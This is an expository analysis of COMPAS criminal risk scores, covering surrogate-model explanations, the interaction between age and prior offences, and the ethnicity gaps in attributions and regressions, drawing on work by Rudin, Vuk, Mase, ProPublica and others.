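*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* examines a surrogate model, a support vector machine that draws a flexible boundary between high and low risk. Its method, GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), sorts people into groups so that each feature has roughly the same effect on everyone within a group.

The method starts with one person and one feature. It keeps a defendant's priors, charge, sex and ethnicity fixed, changes only the age, and records the prediction at each age. The result is called an individual conditional expectation curve. Averaging everyone's curves gives a partial dependence curve, which can misrepresent most of the people behind it if their curves have different shapes. Two invented defendants show the problem:

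| | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No priors, prediction | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ten priors, prediction | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| No priors, minus own average | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Ten priors, minus own average | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Subtracting each person's average removes the difference in level between the two people and leaves only how their values vary with age. If age had the same effect whatever the person's record, the last two rows would be identical. Instead, each person's values lie 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05 away from the mean of the two rows, and the squared distances for both people add up to 0.0475. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this total depends only on interactions between age and other features.

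GADGET calculates such a total for each feature and adds the totals. It then tries every possible cut, such as "more than four priors", and keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum across the two groups. Next it repeats the search inside each group. In the invented example, separating the two people by their priors would reduce the total to zero.

A flexible model can also learn interactions from noise, so Herbinger and colleagues first shuffle the labels at random, retrain the model and recalculate the totals, 200 times for COMPAS. A feature passes if its total in the real data is higher than about 95 per cent of the totals from shuffled data. All five features passed.

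### The four groups

Averaged over everyone, the predicted chance of a high label falls with age. It rises steeply with the number of prior offences up to about ten, then declines slightly. GADGET first divided people at about age 32, then divided each age group by number of prior offences. Dividing people into these four groups removed 86 per cent of the variation caused by interactions, most of it in the curves for age and prior offences.

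Predicted risk tends to be high for defendants of about 20. Among people with few prior offences, it drops very quickly after that age and is low for everyone over 32. It declines only slowly among people with more than four prior offences. Herbinger and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the partial dependence curves with Shapley values.

The surrogate also predicts a slightly higher average risk for Black than for white defendants. This gap and the one between women and men are larger among older people with long records and younger people with few priors than in the other two groups, where both are small. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias about ethnicity and sex. But the gap between types of charge follows the same pattern, and according to Rudin and colleagues, neither COMPAS score uses the current charge. A surrogate can therefore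 show this pattern for a factor that the software does not use.

### Reconstructing the age part of the raw score

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age without training a surrogate. Only the two age terms in Northpointe's formula lower the raw score. A person with no criminal history, the least risky interview answers and a first arrest at their current age should therefore have the lowest possible score for that age, determined by the age terms alone. If the data contain at least one such person at most ages, the lowest scores at those ages show the effect of age. The missing interview answers don't matter, because riskier answers can only raise a score above this minimum.

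The argument needs several assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms for current age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- No subscale ever lowers the score.
- The lowest score at a given age belongs to people whose first arrest came at that age and whose subscales add nothing.
- The data include such people at most ages.

Rudin and colleagues could check the last assumption only for the subscales they could largely rebuild from public records. For the 12 items on work and education, they had to rely on the assumption being plausible.

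The curve for the violent score was fitted to 92 people with no known criminal history. The age part of the score falls by 0.205 a year until about 22, by 0.070 until about 34, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that. This part is about −2.72 at age 23 and −3.55 at 35, so a person's score falls by roughly as much between 18 and 22 as between 23 and 35. The curve for the general score also bends, but less sharply.

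This curve can't reveal an interaction between age and criminal history, because it comes from people without a criminal history. To look for one, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the effect of age from everyone's raw score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history. They did this once with age as an additional feature and once without it. If COMPAS combined age with criminal history, the models should have done clearly better when they had age. These are the typical errors for the violent score, in raw-score points:

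| Model | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.453 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues regard the two columns as almost identical. Age reduced the error in every model, but only by 2 or 3 per cent, and by even less for the general score. Either a weak interaction or a small mistake in the fitted age curve could explain the improvement. A strong interaction looks unlikely, but the test has limited power because none of the models predicted the remainder well. An interaction with something that the public records measure badly would also be hard to detect.

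The reconstruction of criminal history was much less successful. Removing the estimated effect of past violence from the violent score barely changed how well the models predicted the remainder. Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violent score of 1. Rudin and colleagues argue that this should be impossible unless someone entered his record wrongly or left it out.

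### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the published equation a "clearly informal description". They added that a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss how the company transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect of age in the software is nonlinear, as they had inferred, and asked whether the true formula uses a transformed version of age, in which case it would still be a sum.

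According to Rudin and colleagues, the company also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed features. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so this description also suggests that the score is based on a sum. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* lists six inputs to the risk assessment and describes most of the 137 questionnaire items as measures of need. Neither statement rules out an interaction, since one of the transformed inputs could combine age with criminal history.

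Jackson and Mendoza raised two objections to the tests. First, the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, from which a model can partly infer current age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The second objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated part of the analysis for the general score using arrests, the lower edge of the remainder became somewhat clearer. COMPAS may therefore depend on criminal history more than their original results suggested.

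### How a sum can produce an interaction

Suppose the violent raw score is the reconstructed age part plus 0.1 for each prior offence, and any score above −2.4 is labelled high. Both numbers are invented.

| Priors | Raw score at 23 | Label at 23 | Raw score at 35 | Label at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.72 | Low | −3.55 | Low |
| 4 | −2.32 | High | −3.15 | Low |
| 13 | −1.42 | High | −2.25 | High |

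The raw score contains no interaction between age and prior offences. Four priors add 0.4 at either age, and the younger person scores 0.83 higher in every row. The labels, however, can suggest an interaction. Going from no priors to four changes the label only for the 23-year-old, which alone would suggest that a record counts only against younger people. Going from four to 13 changes it only for the 35-year-old, which would suggest the opposite.

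The 23-year-old with four priors and the 35-year-old with 13 match the two defendants whom Vuk and colleagues compared. The younger defendant's score was explained by youth combined with record, and the older defendant's mainly by record. The invented rule reproduces this contrast, since the younger person would get a low label if he were 35 or had no priors, while the older person would still get a high label at 23. The contrast is therefore not evidence that COMPAS does more than add the effects of age and prior offences.

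A surrogate predicts a probability, because people of the same age with the same number of priors can have different labels. Suppose the interview answers move people's raw scores by up to 0.5 either way from the average for their age and record, with every amount equally likely, and the cut-off already allows for that average. The share of people labelled high would then be:

| Priors | Age 19 | Age 23 | Age 35 | Age 45 |
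|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 25% |

With no priors, the share drops to zero within a few years and stays there. With 13 priors, it remains near 100 per cent until about age 30 and then falls gradually. These curves come from a purely additive formula, but they are much the same as those GADGET found in the support vector machine.

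The same arithmetic can reproduce the gaps by ethnicity, sex and charge. If one group's interview answers added 0.1 to its raw scores at every age, its share of high labels would rise by 10 percentage points among 23-year-olds with no priors and among 35-year-olds with 13. The share would not change among 23-year-olds with 13 priors or 35-year-olds with four, because none of them are close enough to the cut-off. Larger gaps among older people with long records are therefore weak evidence that COMPAS treats ethnicity differently for them. The gaps still matter to these people, because a small difference in the raw score changes more of their labels.

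Leaving out age at first arrest could add to the interaction. The published formula includes this feature, but the five-feature surrogates don't. Suppose the raw score falls by 0.03 for each year of current age and by 0.04 for each year of age at first arrest. If two people aged 23 and 33 are each arrested for the first time, their scores differ by 0.7, because both ages differ by ten years. If both had instead been first arrested at 18, their scores would differ by only 0.3. A surrogate that uses only current age and priors would therefore show the score falling more slowly with age for people with a record, even if it predicted raw scores. This explanation depends on COMPAS giving real weight to age at first arrest, which Rudin and colleagues could not detect.

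Any claim about an interaction therefore has to specify the output. Converting raw scores to deciles can also create an interaction, because the deciles cover unequal ranges of the raw score. A surrogate model meant to show how the software calculates scores should predict raw scores and include age at first arrest as a feature. If the interaction between age and prior offences largely disappeared in that model, the cut-off and the missing feature would probably explain the interaction detected with GADGET.

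The label may matter more to a defendant than the raw score. If four priors on a record belong to someone else, correcting the error lowers the raw score by 0.4 for both the 23-year-old in the example and a 35-year-old with the same record, but it changes only the 23-year-old's label.

### How long a record took to build

The 35-year-old in the example has thirteen priors and the younger person has four, but the 35-year-old has also had more time to acquire them. If both records began at 18, the younger person has acquired 0.8 priors a year and the older one 0.76. These rates are close, and so are the two invented raw scores, −2.32 and −2.25. A rule that adds up age and priors can therefore behave a little like one that measures the rate of offending.

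The resemblance is limited because a count of priors doesn't show when the offences happened. A 35-year-old with 13 priors before the age of 25 and none since has the same count as one who acquired all 13 in the past three years. Rudin and colleagues point out that if COMPAS only adds separate terms, it doesn't use the rate at which someone has offended over time. They cite work by Shawn Bushway and Anne Piehl (2007) on age and criminal history in sentencing as a sign that such a measure could be useful. Surrogates trained on a simple count of priors also lack this information.

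### Youth as a risk and as an excuse

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) examines the legal difficulty raised by a high-risk label that depends on someone's youth. Young people tend to be more impulsive, more open to pressure from friends and less worried about what they could lose. These traits make a new offence more likely, but they also make young people less blameworthy. The US Supreme Court relied on that reduced blame when it barred the death penalty for juveniles in 2005 and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in 2012. Many sentencing laws also treat youth as a reason for leniency in people over 18.

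A judge can consistently treat youth as increasing risk and reducing blame, as long as the judge keeps the two separate. Stevenson and Slobogin worry that "high risk" sounds like a judgement of someone's character. A judge who doesn't know that the label comes mostly from age may treat the defendant as more blameworthy because of it, although nobody thinks that being young is blameworthy. They compare this with a 1977 Florida case in which the trial court accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was gruesome. The state's supreme court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had caused the gruesomeness.

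Stevenson and Slobogin estimate that age alone can explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in the violent score, far more than criminal history, sex or ethnicity. Rudin and colleagues object that the estimate assumes linear effects and, like other surrogates, leaves out the interview answers. The estimate is therefore doubtful as a measure of how much weight COMPAS itself gives to age, but young defendants in Broward still had much higher violent scores.

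Evidence from Virginia suggests that such scores do lead to harsher sentences. The state uses a different tool, which also gives heavy weight to youth. The law review comment *Young and Dangerous* reports findings by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that after Virginia adopted the tool, offenders under 23 were 4 per cent more likely to be incarcerated than older ones and received sentences 13 per cent longer. If judges had fully followed the tool's recommendations, the figures would have been 15 and 60 per cent. Judges evidently made some allowance for youth, but not enough to cancel the tool's effect.

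The argument about blame applies most directly to sentencing and is less relevant to pretrial decisions like Broward's. At sentencing, it concerns defendants who have a high label because they are young, and the interaction between age and priors determines which defendants those are. In the invented example, a 23-year-old with four priors has a high label that a 35-year-old with the same record would not have. A 23-year-old with 13 priors would have a high label even at 35. A judge weighing youth as a reason for leniency would learn more from being told that only the first defendant's high label depends on being young than from a list of attributions in which age comes near the top for both.

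## Comparing explanations for Black and white defendants

If a model gives younger people higher scores, the younger of two groups will tend to score higher. Black defendants in Broward tended to be younger than white defendants and to have longer records, so explanations for the two groups would differ on average even if a model ignored ethnicity. Researchers need explanations for everyone in the data to find out how much of the difference comes from age and record.

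### The procedure

The researcher computes an explanation for every defendant, ideally from a model trained on other people. Every explanation must use the same reference group. Comparing defendants only with others of the same ethnicity would give ethnicity an attribution of zero for everybody.

The researcher next plots each person as a point, for example with the number of priors on the horizontal axis, the attribution for priors on the vertical axis, and colour showing recorded ethnicity. If the two colours overlap at every number of priors, the model treats priors alike in both groups, even if one group has more people with many priors. If the colours separate, age may still be the cause, because the effect of priors can depend on age. The researcher therefore compares people of similar age with similar numbers of priors, such as those aged 25 to 29 with three to five priors, and leaves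 out any combination that contains only one group. Repeating the calculation on resampled data shows how large a gap chance could produce.

### Three sources of a gap

Average predictions may differ between the groups simply because the groups differ in age or record. Suppose a surrogate model predicts a 60 per cent chance of a higher-risk label for everyone under 25 and a 30 per cent chance for everyone else. If 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants are under 25, the group averages are 42 and 36 per cent, even though the predictions are the same for Black and white defendants of the same age.

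A model can also treat equal records differently. It might give a 23-year-old man with four priors a 70 per cent chance if he is Black and 60 per cent if he is white. Matching people on age and priors, however closely, doesn't remove this gap. In a surrogate model, the gap may arise because ethnicity is a proxy for interview answers missing from the public data, so it doesn't prove that COMPAS treats the two men differently.

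Finally, criminal records may capture a different share of each group's offences. If police recorded half of all offences by Black residents and a quarter of those by white residents, a Black man and a white man who had each committed eight offences would have four and two recorded priors, respectively. A model that adds 5 points per prior, whatever the person's ethnicity, would score the Black man 10 points higher for the same conduct. Matching defendants on priors would hide the problem, because a white man with four recorded priors would have committed 16 offences, compared with eight for a Black man with the same record.

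Matching on age and priors therefore removes gaps caused by differences in the groups' ages, but also gaps caused by unequal policing. A gap that remains after matching suggests a cause in the model or in a factor left out of the matching.

### What age alone can produce

Rudin and colleagues report a median age at assessment of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On their reconstructed age curve, this six-year difference corresponds to about 0.42 points on the violent raw score and 0.34 points on the general raw score.

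To see what this does to error rates, Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The pattern was consistent across ten random parts of the data. The corresponding gaps for the general COMPAS score are 21 and 20 points. The rule and the score flag different numbers of people, so this comparison does not show that age explains half of the COMPAS gaps. But a rule that uses only age can produce the pattern that ProPublica objected to, and Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple model using age and prior offences had gaps as large as those of COMPAS.

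They suggest comparing error rates within age groups instead, but acknowledge that any policy that singles out young people will fall more heavily on Black defendants, even if it treats everyone of the same age alike. They also argue that age is a reasonable input because ethnicity doesn't cause age. That is true of people in general, but the Broward file contains only people police arrested. If police arrest young Black men more readily than young white men, policing accounts for part of the difference in median age.

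### The plot of interaction scores

Vuk and colleagues plotted how important each combination of age and priors, such as low age with high priors, was for each of their 3,373 defendants. A point's height shows the importance of the combination, and its horizontal position shows the forest's predicted chance of a high violent score. Each ethnic group has a curve smoothed with LOESS, which fits a small regression around each level of predicted risk and gives the nearest people the most weight. The height of the curve is therefore the typical importance for that group at that level of risk.

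The plot shows that people with the same prediction can have very different interaction scores, as the two defendants at 84 per cent do. Vuk and colleagues discuss those two but don't interpret the difference between the curves, and they report no test of it in the main text.

Even a clear separation between the curves would be hard to interpret, because the plot compares Black and white defendants with equal predicted risk, who may differ in age and record. Suppose the forest adds 5 points for being Black and otherwise scores everyone the same way. At a prediction of 84 per cent, the white defendants' ages and records would be worth 84 points, and the Black defendants' 79. The two groups would differ in age or record at every level of predicted risk, and their interaction scores could differ for that reason alone.

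A better comparison would group defendants into narrow bands of age and priors and, within each band, subtract the white defendants' average interaction score from the Black defendants' average. Repeatedly shuffling the ethnicity labels within each band would show how often chance produces a difference as large. The result should also hold at different settings of *ε*, the threshold that determines which of the forest's questions count. Vuk and colleagues repeat their plot with a threshold ten times as high, so readers can at least check whether the curves keep their shape.

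### Cohort Shapley values for 5,278 defendants

In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) explained the COMPAS labels directly, without training a surrogate. They used the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression sample and counted a general score of 5 or more as higher risk. Their features were ethnicity, sex, charge, age in three bands and priors in five bands.

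For each defendant, the method calculates conditional Shapley values from the labels of real people who match on the features revealed so far. These are the average attributions, in percentage points:

| Feature | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | +6.7 | −10.1 | 16.8 |
| Priors | +1.6 | −2.4 | 4.0 |
| Age | +1.2 | −1.8 | 3.0 |
| Charge | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
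| Sex | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | +9.8 | −14.8 | 24.6 |

The attribution for ethnicity was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every white defendant. The difference was larger among men (18.4 points) than among women (11.0).

Because these attributions are conditional, ethnicity's share partly reflects its correlation with age and prior offences. In a fifth of the orders, ethnicity comes first and is assigned the whole difference of 24.6 points, including everything due to age and prior offences. These orders contribute 4.9 of the 16.8 points. In the remaining orders ethnicity still adds about 15 points on average, so age and prior offences, as measured here, leave much of the difference unexplained.

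However, the age bands are coarse. Both median ages, 27 and 33, fall in the band from 25 to 45, so the method treats a typical Black defendant and a typical white defendant as the same age. Some of the credit given to ethnicity must therefore belong to age differences within that band. Narrower bands would help but leave fewer people in each comparison. The five features already allow 120 combinations, with an average of 44 people in each.

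Mase and colleagues also calculated attributions for re-arrest, where the difference due to ethnicity was 8.0 points, less than half the 16.8 for the label. Subtracting the label from the outcome gives an error of 1 for a person labelled low risk and later arrested, −1 for a person labelled higher risk and not arrested, and 0 when the label was right. In the later version of the study, Mase and colleagues put ethnicity's average effect on this error at −0.036 for Black defendants and +0.054 for white defendants. Police arrested Black defendants less often than their labels implied, and white defendants more often.

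A label can produce this result even if it means the same thing in both groups, so the result alone does not show that COMPAS overstates Black defendants' risk. Suppose police re-arrest 60 per cent of people labelled higher risk and 30 per cent of people labelled low risk, whatever their ethnicity. If 60 of 100 Black defendants have the higher-risk label, police re-arrest 48 of the 100, 12 fewer than were labelled higher risk. If 30 of 100 white defendants have it, police re-arrest 39, nine more than were labelled higher risk. The errors differ because a yes-or-no label treats a 60 per cent risk as certain and a 30 per cent risk as zero, and more Black defendants have the higher-risk label. The finding is therefore another form of the dispute over error rates.

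Mase and colleagues measured the uncertainty by recalculating 1,000 times, each time giving every defendant a new random weight. The average effects of ethnicity on the error stayed clearly negative for Black defendants and clearly positive for white defendants, for both men and women. The same method works for one person, because everyone keeps some weight in every recalculation. The uncertainty was much wider for one Black defendant than for the group averages. They had picked this defendant for having an extreme attribution, and their calculation did not account for that selection.

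Some individuals go against the group pattern. In the calculations for false positives or false negatives, ethnicity counts against a small number of white defendants and in favour of a small number of Black ones. Mase and colleagues point to two women, one Black and one white, who were otherwise identical in the data. Both were under 25, had four to six priors and faced a felony charge. For women, sex also affects the error more than ethnicity does. It lowers their average error by 0.082, which means the labels overstate women's re-arrests.

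Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a missing variable could change the size of an effect or reverse it. They leave the choice of variables to people who know the courts.

### How the reference group changes the gap

Watson found that the difference between explanations for Black and white defendants can depend on whom the defendants are compared with. He took the 264 people whose predicted violent scores were in the top 5 per cent. About 94 per cent of them were Black, against 60 per cent of the whole dataset. When he first compared this group with everyone in the data, age and priors generally received the largest attributions.

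He then compared them with 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one prior but whose predicted scores were in the lower half. This narrower comparison was meant to explain why the forest rated these defendants so much higher than other fairly young people with a record. Using the marginal approach, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, Watson found a larger gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for ethnicity than in the comparison with everyone. Chance alone would rarely produce such a change (*t* = 3.874). Under the other two approaches he tried, priors and age dominated the explanations.

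A different ethnic mix in the reference group can't by itself explain the larger gap. Suppose the forest added exactly one point to every Black defendant's score. If the reference group were the whole dataset, which is 60 per cent Black, the attribution to ethnicity would be +0.40 for a Black defendant and −0.60 for a white one. If it were the 356 people, of whom 48 per cent were Black, the attributions would be +0.52 and −0.48. The gap is one point in both cases. For the gap to grow, the effect of ethnicity in the forest has to vary with age, priors or another feature, and people for whom the effect is larger have to make up more of the narrower group than of the whole dataset.

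The evidence for this is weak. If 94 per cent of the 264 were Black, the comparison includes at most about 16 white defendants. All the attributions also come from one forest, and the *t* statistic doesn't account for how they might change if the forest were retrained.

Watson illustrates the method with a 21-year-old Black defendant who has one prior offence and is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. The defendant values a lawsuit at 5 if the tool is biased and at −1 if it isn't. At even odds a lawsuit is worth 2, and it is worthwhile whenever the chance of bias is above one in six. Both reference groups therefore lead to the same advice, though the narrower one makes the case look stronger. In the experiment, Watson treats the forest as if it were the real tool. An actual defendant couldn't, because the forest had ethnicity as an input and COMPAS does not.

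### Ethnicity and re-arrest at different ages

The most recent comparison by age, by Xiong and Gao (2026) in *Technical Report*, looks at re-arrest after the assessment and not at the scores. They asked how much of the variation in re-arrest within two years is explained by ethnicity, by sex and by age. They assumed that these three features influence a person's prior offences and current charge, and that all five influence re-arrest.

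They simulated artificial defendants from this model, using a random number at each step to represent unmeasured factors. They then redrew each defendant's ethnicity, kept the other random numbers fixed, and recalculated prior offences, charge and outcome in turn. The explained share is the variance of the resulting change in the outcome divided by twice the variance of the outcome. It is 0 if redrawing ethnicity never changes the outcome and 1 if it changes the outcome as much as replacing the defendant with another random one would.

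Over all ages, the share was 0.128 for age, 0.050 for ethnicity and 0.034 for sex. Within age groups, the results were:

| Age group | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.035 | 0.103 |
| 25 to 45 | 0.049 | 0.019 |
| Over 45 | 0.100 | 0.026 |

This calculation doesn't use the COMPAS score, so the table can't show that COMPAS treats ethnicity differently at different ages. GADGET found a wider gap between Black and white defendants among older people with long records, but that gap was in predicted labels, so neither result confirms the other. Like any study of re-arrest, this one also depends on whom police arrest.

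The rise with age is uncertain. When Xiong and Gao replaced their flexible model with a linear one, ethnicity's share over all ages fell from 0.050 to 0.004. Age remained the most important of the three features, but its share also fell, to 0.034. They don't report the linear results by age group, and their table by age group has no standard errors. Ethnicity's share can also rise without any change in its effect, because other influences on re-arrest vary less among older people. In a separate regression, the difference in re-arrest between Black and white men was somewhat larger over 45 than between 25 and 45, but the change could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19). Xiong and Gao also used ProPublica's uncorrected file of 7,214 people.

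The regression results are another reason not to rely on a single Black–white comparison. Among men aged 25 to 45, the odds of re-arrest were about a third lower for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among women of the same age, the coefficients imply odds about 19 per cent higher for white defendants. The difference among women is small enough to be due to chance, but the contrast between men and women is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), and averaging over both sexes would hide it.

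### Hispanic and other defendants

ProPublica's regression sample for the general score contains 894 people whom the sheriff's office recorded as neither Black nor white. That is enough to estimate an average for all of them, but too few to match them closely with other defendants. Even if they were treated as a single group, dividing them by sex, charge, three age bands and five bands of priors would leave about 15 people per combination. With 15 people, the standard error of a share near one half is 13 percentage points, so a comparison could easily miss a real gap of 10 points.

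Xiong and Gao kept Hispanic defendants separate and merged Asian and Native American defendants into "other". They found that, among men aged 25 to 45, Hispanic defendants had lower odds of re-arrest than Black defendants, but finer comparisons were too imprecise to be useful. Their estimate of how the pattern differs for Hispanic women over 45 has a standard error of 0.69 in log-odds, so the estimated odds could plausibly be off by a factor of nearly four in either direction.

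*The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) focuses on Hispanic defendants in the same Broward data and reports evidence of a disparate impact on them. Hamilton argues that a tool developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities, because the factors it uses may not mean the same thing in every culture. Her measures of accuracy and fairness compare groups, so they suit a small sample better than individual explanations do. A surrogate can produce an explanation for any Hispanic defendant, but it has learned from few similar people, and there are too few matches to check the explanation against.

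Hamilton compares Hispanic defendants with everyone else, which makes the comparison group as large as possible but combines two groups with very different scores. COMPAS labelled 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants as higher risk, or 49 per cent of the two groups together. If the figure for Hispanic defendants were 42 per cent, they would appear to receive lower scores than everyone else, even though their scores would be higher than those of white defendants. Comparing them separately with Black and with white defendants would avoid this, and the sample is large enough for both comparisons if it is not divided further.

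## Testing whether ethnicity matters once age and criminal history are counted

Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap between Black and white defendants' scores. That leaves open whether Black and white defendants with the same age and record get different scores. Ethnicity isn't an input, so a real difference would have to come from other inputs, such as interview answers or details of criminal history that a count of prior offences leaves out. Errors in the data can also create an apparent difference.

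ProPublica illustrated the issue with pairs of defendants. In one pair, a white defendant listed with three drink-driving offences and a battery had a score of 1, while a Black defendant with two misdemeanours had a 6. Rudin and colleagues searched the county clerk's records and found only two drink-driving cases for the white defendant, both on the same day and so possibly from one arrest. A proper test has to include all the defendants because, as they also argue, pairs hand-picked from a database with many errors can seem to support almost any conclusion.

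### ProPublica's regressions

ProPublica used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to predict the log-odds of a higher-risk label. The features were sex, age band, recorded ethnicity, number of priors, degree of the charge, and re-arrest within two years. The weight, or coefficient, for being Black rather than white was 0.477 for the general score (standard error 0.069) and 0.659 for the violent score (standard error 0.108). Chance alone would very rarely produce coefficients this large. Being Black raised the log-odds as much as 1.8 extra priors in the general model and 4.8 in the violent model, where each prior adds less.

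ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher general score and 77 per cent more likely to get a higher violent score. These figures need careful interpretation because logistic regression works with odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25, since the label applies once for every four times it doesn't. A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds by 1.61, and one of 0.659 multiplies them by 1.93, but the effect on the probability depends on the person's starting probability.

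The 45 per cent applies to the regression's baseline, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later arrest. If he is white, his odds of a higher-risk label are 0.217, a probability of 18 per cent. Multiplying the odds by 1.61 gives 0.350, or 26 per cent, which is 45 per cent higher. The same coefficients give these results for other men with a felony charge and no later arrest:

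| Age and priors | White | Black | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, none | 5% | 8% | 56% |
| 25 to 45, none | 18% | 26% | 45% |
| Under 25, four | 70% | 79% | 13% |
| 25 to 45, ten | 76% | 84% | 10% |

The 45 per cent figure is therefore wrong for Black defendants in general. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted its ratios. ProPublica replied that the gap existed but didn't address the calculation.

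### What the regressions hold constant

Re-arrest is an odd thing to control for because, as Rudin and colleagues note, that information didn't exist when COMPAS calculated the score. ProPublica later cited this control in response to criticism that it had ignored the groups' different re-arrest rates.

But controlling for re-arrest changes what the coefficient for ethnicity measures. Comparing ethnic groups' labels among people with no new arrest compares their false positive rates, and doing so among people with a new arrest compares their false negative rates. The coefficient therefore combines the gaps in both rates, after adjusting for age, sex, priors and charge.

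Controlling for re-arrest also doesn't fully account for risk. Suppose two men have the same age and record, but one is out of work and has a 60 per cent chance of re-arrest, while the other has a job and a 30 per cent chance. If neither is re-arrested, the regression treats them as equally risky. If unemployment is more common among Black defendants than white defendants, an accurate score that takes work into account would still produce a positive coefficient for being Black.

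ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands and gave each band its own level. In the 2018 version of their paper, Rudin and colleagues mistakenly objected that the regression assumed a linear effect of age. In the version published in 2020, they corrected this and objected instead that the bands are too broad, particularly for young people.

The corrected objection is sound. On Rudin and colleagues' reconstructed age curve, the general raw score falls by about 0.87 points between 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression treats everyone in that band as the same age. Since Black defendants tend to be younger, the coefficient for ethnicity probably includes some of the effect of age, though how much is unclear. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on 5,759 people, the coefficient was 0.521, slightly higher than ProPublica's, but they kept the same age bands, so this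 doesn't test their objection.

### Predicting the part of the score that age leaves over

Even a regression with exact ages could not show whether COMPAS uses ethnicity, because another model might fit the scores equally well without using ethnicity. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes this objection to ProPublica's conclusion. In an extreme case, if every Black defendant were under 30 and every white defendant over 30, a rule based on age and a rule based on ethnicity could make identical predictions, and no one could tell from the scores which rule the software used.

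Rudin and colleagues looked for such alternatives by adapting the test they had used for age. They again predicted what was left of the raw score after subtracting the estimated effect of age, and compared models with and without ethnicity. Both included current age and age at first arrest. They reasoned that the missing subscales, on work, education and drug use, were highly correlated with ethnicity. If those subscales had a large effect on the scores, adding ethnicity should improve the predictions by partly standing in for them.

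These are the typical errors in the 2020 version, in raw-score points:

| Model | General, without ethnicity | General, with | Violent, without ethnicity | Violent, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

The 2018 version gives almost the same results. With boosted trees, adding ethnicity lowers the error from 0.520 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.450 to 0.439 for the violent score. Because the improvement is only 2 or 3 per cent, Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on ethnicity after accounting for age and criminal history.

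The result shows that ethnicity adds little to predictions of the raw score, compared with everything else the models fail to predict. It doesn't show that the effect is zero or too small to matter to a defendant. Suppose half the defendants are Black, and COMPAS gives each of them a score *d* points higher than a white defendant of the same age and record. A model that ignores ethnicity will be wrong by an extra *d*/2 in one direction or the other, which adds *d*²/4 to its average squared error. In the 2020 figures for boosted trees and the general score, adding ethnicity lowers the squared error from 0.271 to 0.256. That drop of 0.015 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.25 points, which on the reconstructed curve is as much as being four years younger for someone under 33. The same calculation for the violent score gives about 0.18 points.

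These figures are rough because part of the improvement may be due to chance and the effect may differ between people. But they show that the test doesn't contradict ProPublica's coefficient, although Rudin and colleagues suggest it does. If raw scores scatter around the predictions as logistic regression assumes, a coefficient of 0.477 corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of the typical error, or 0.14 points. Including ethnicity would then lower the error only from 0.521 to about 0.516, a smaller improvement than Rudin and colleagues found.

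A large effect on a few people would be just as hard to detect. If being Black raised the score by 0.5 points for one defendant in ten, and ethnicity made no difference for the rest, adding it to the model would lower the error by only about 0.006.

The test also can't identify the source of any gap. The missing interview answers may have little effect on the score, or they may have a large effect but differ less between ethnic groups than Rudin and colleagues assumed.

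### The range of models that fit the scores

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici consider all models of a certain kind that fit the violent score well, rather than comparing a few, and find the range of how much they rely on a feature. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by randomly swapping its values between people and seeing how much worse the model's predictions become. A reliance of 2 means the average squared error doubles, and 1 means it doesn't change, so the model doesn't rely on the feature. They fitted a flexible reference model to 500 of the 3,373 Black and white defendants and used the other 2,873 to measure reliance. A model of the same kind counted as fitting well if its error was at most about 10 per cent higher than the reference model's.

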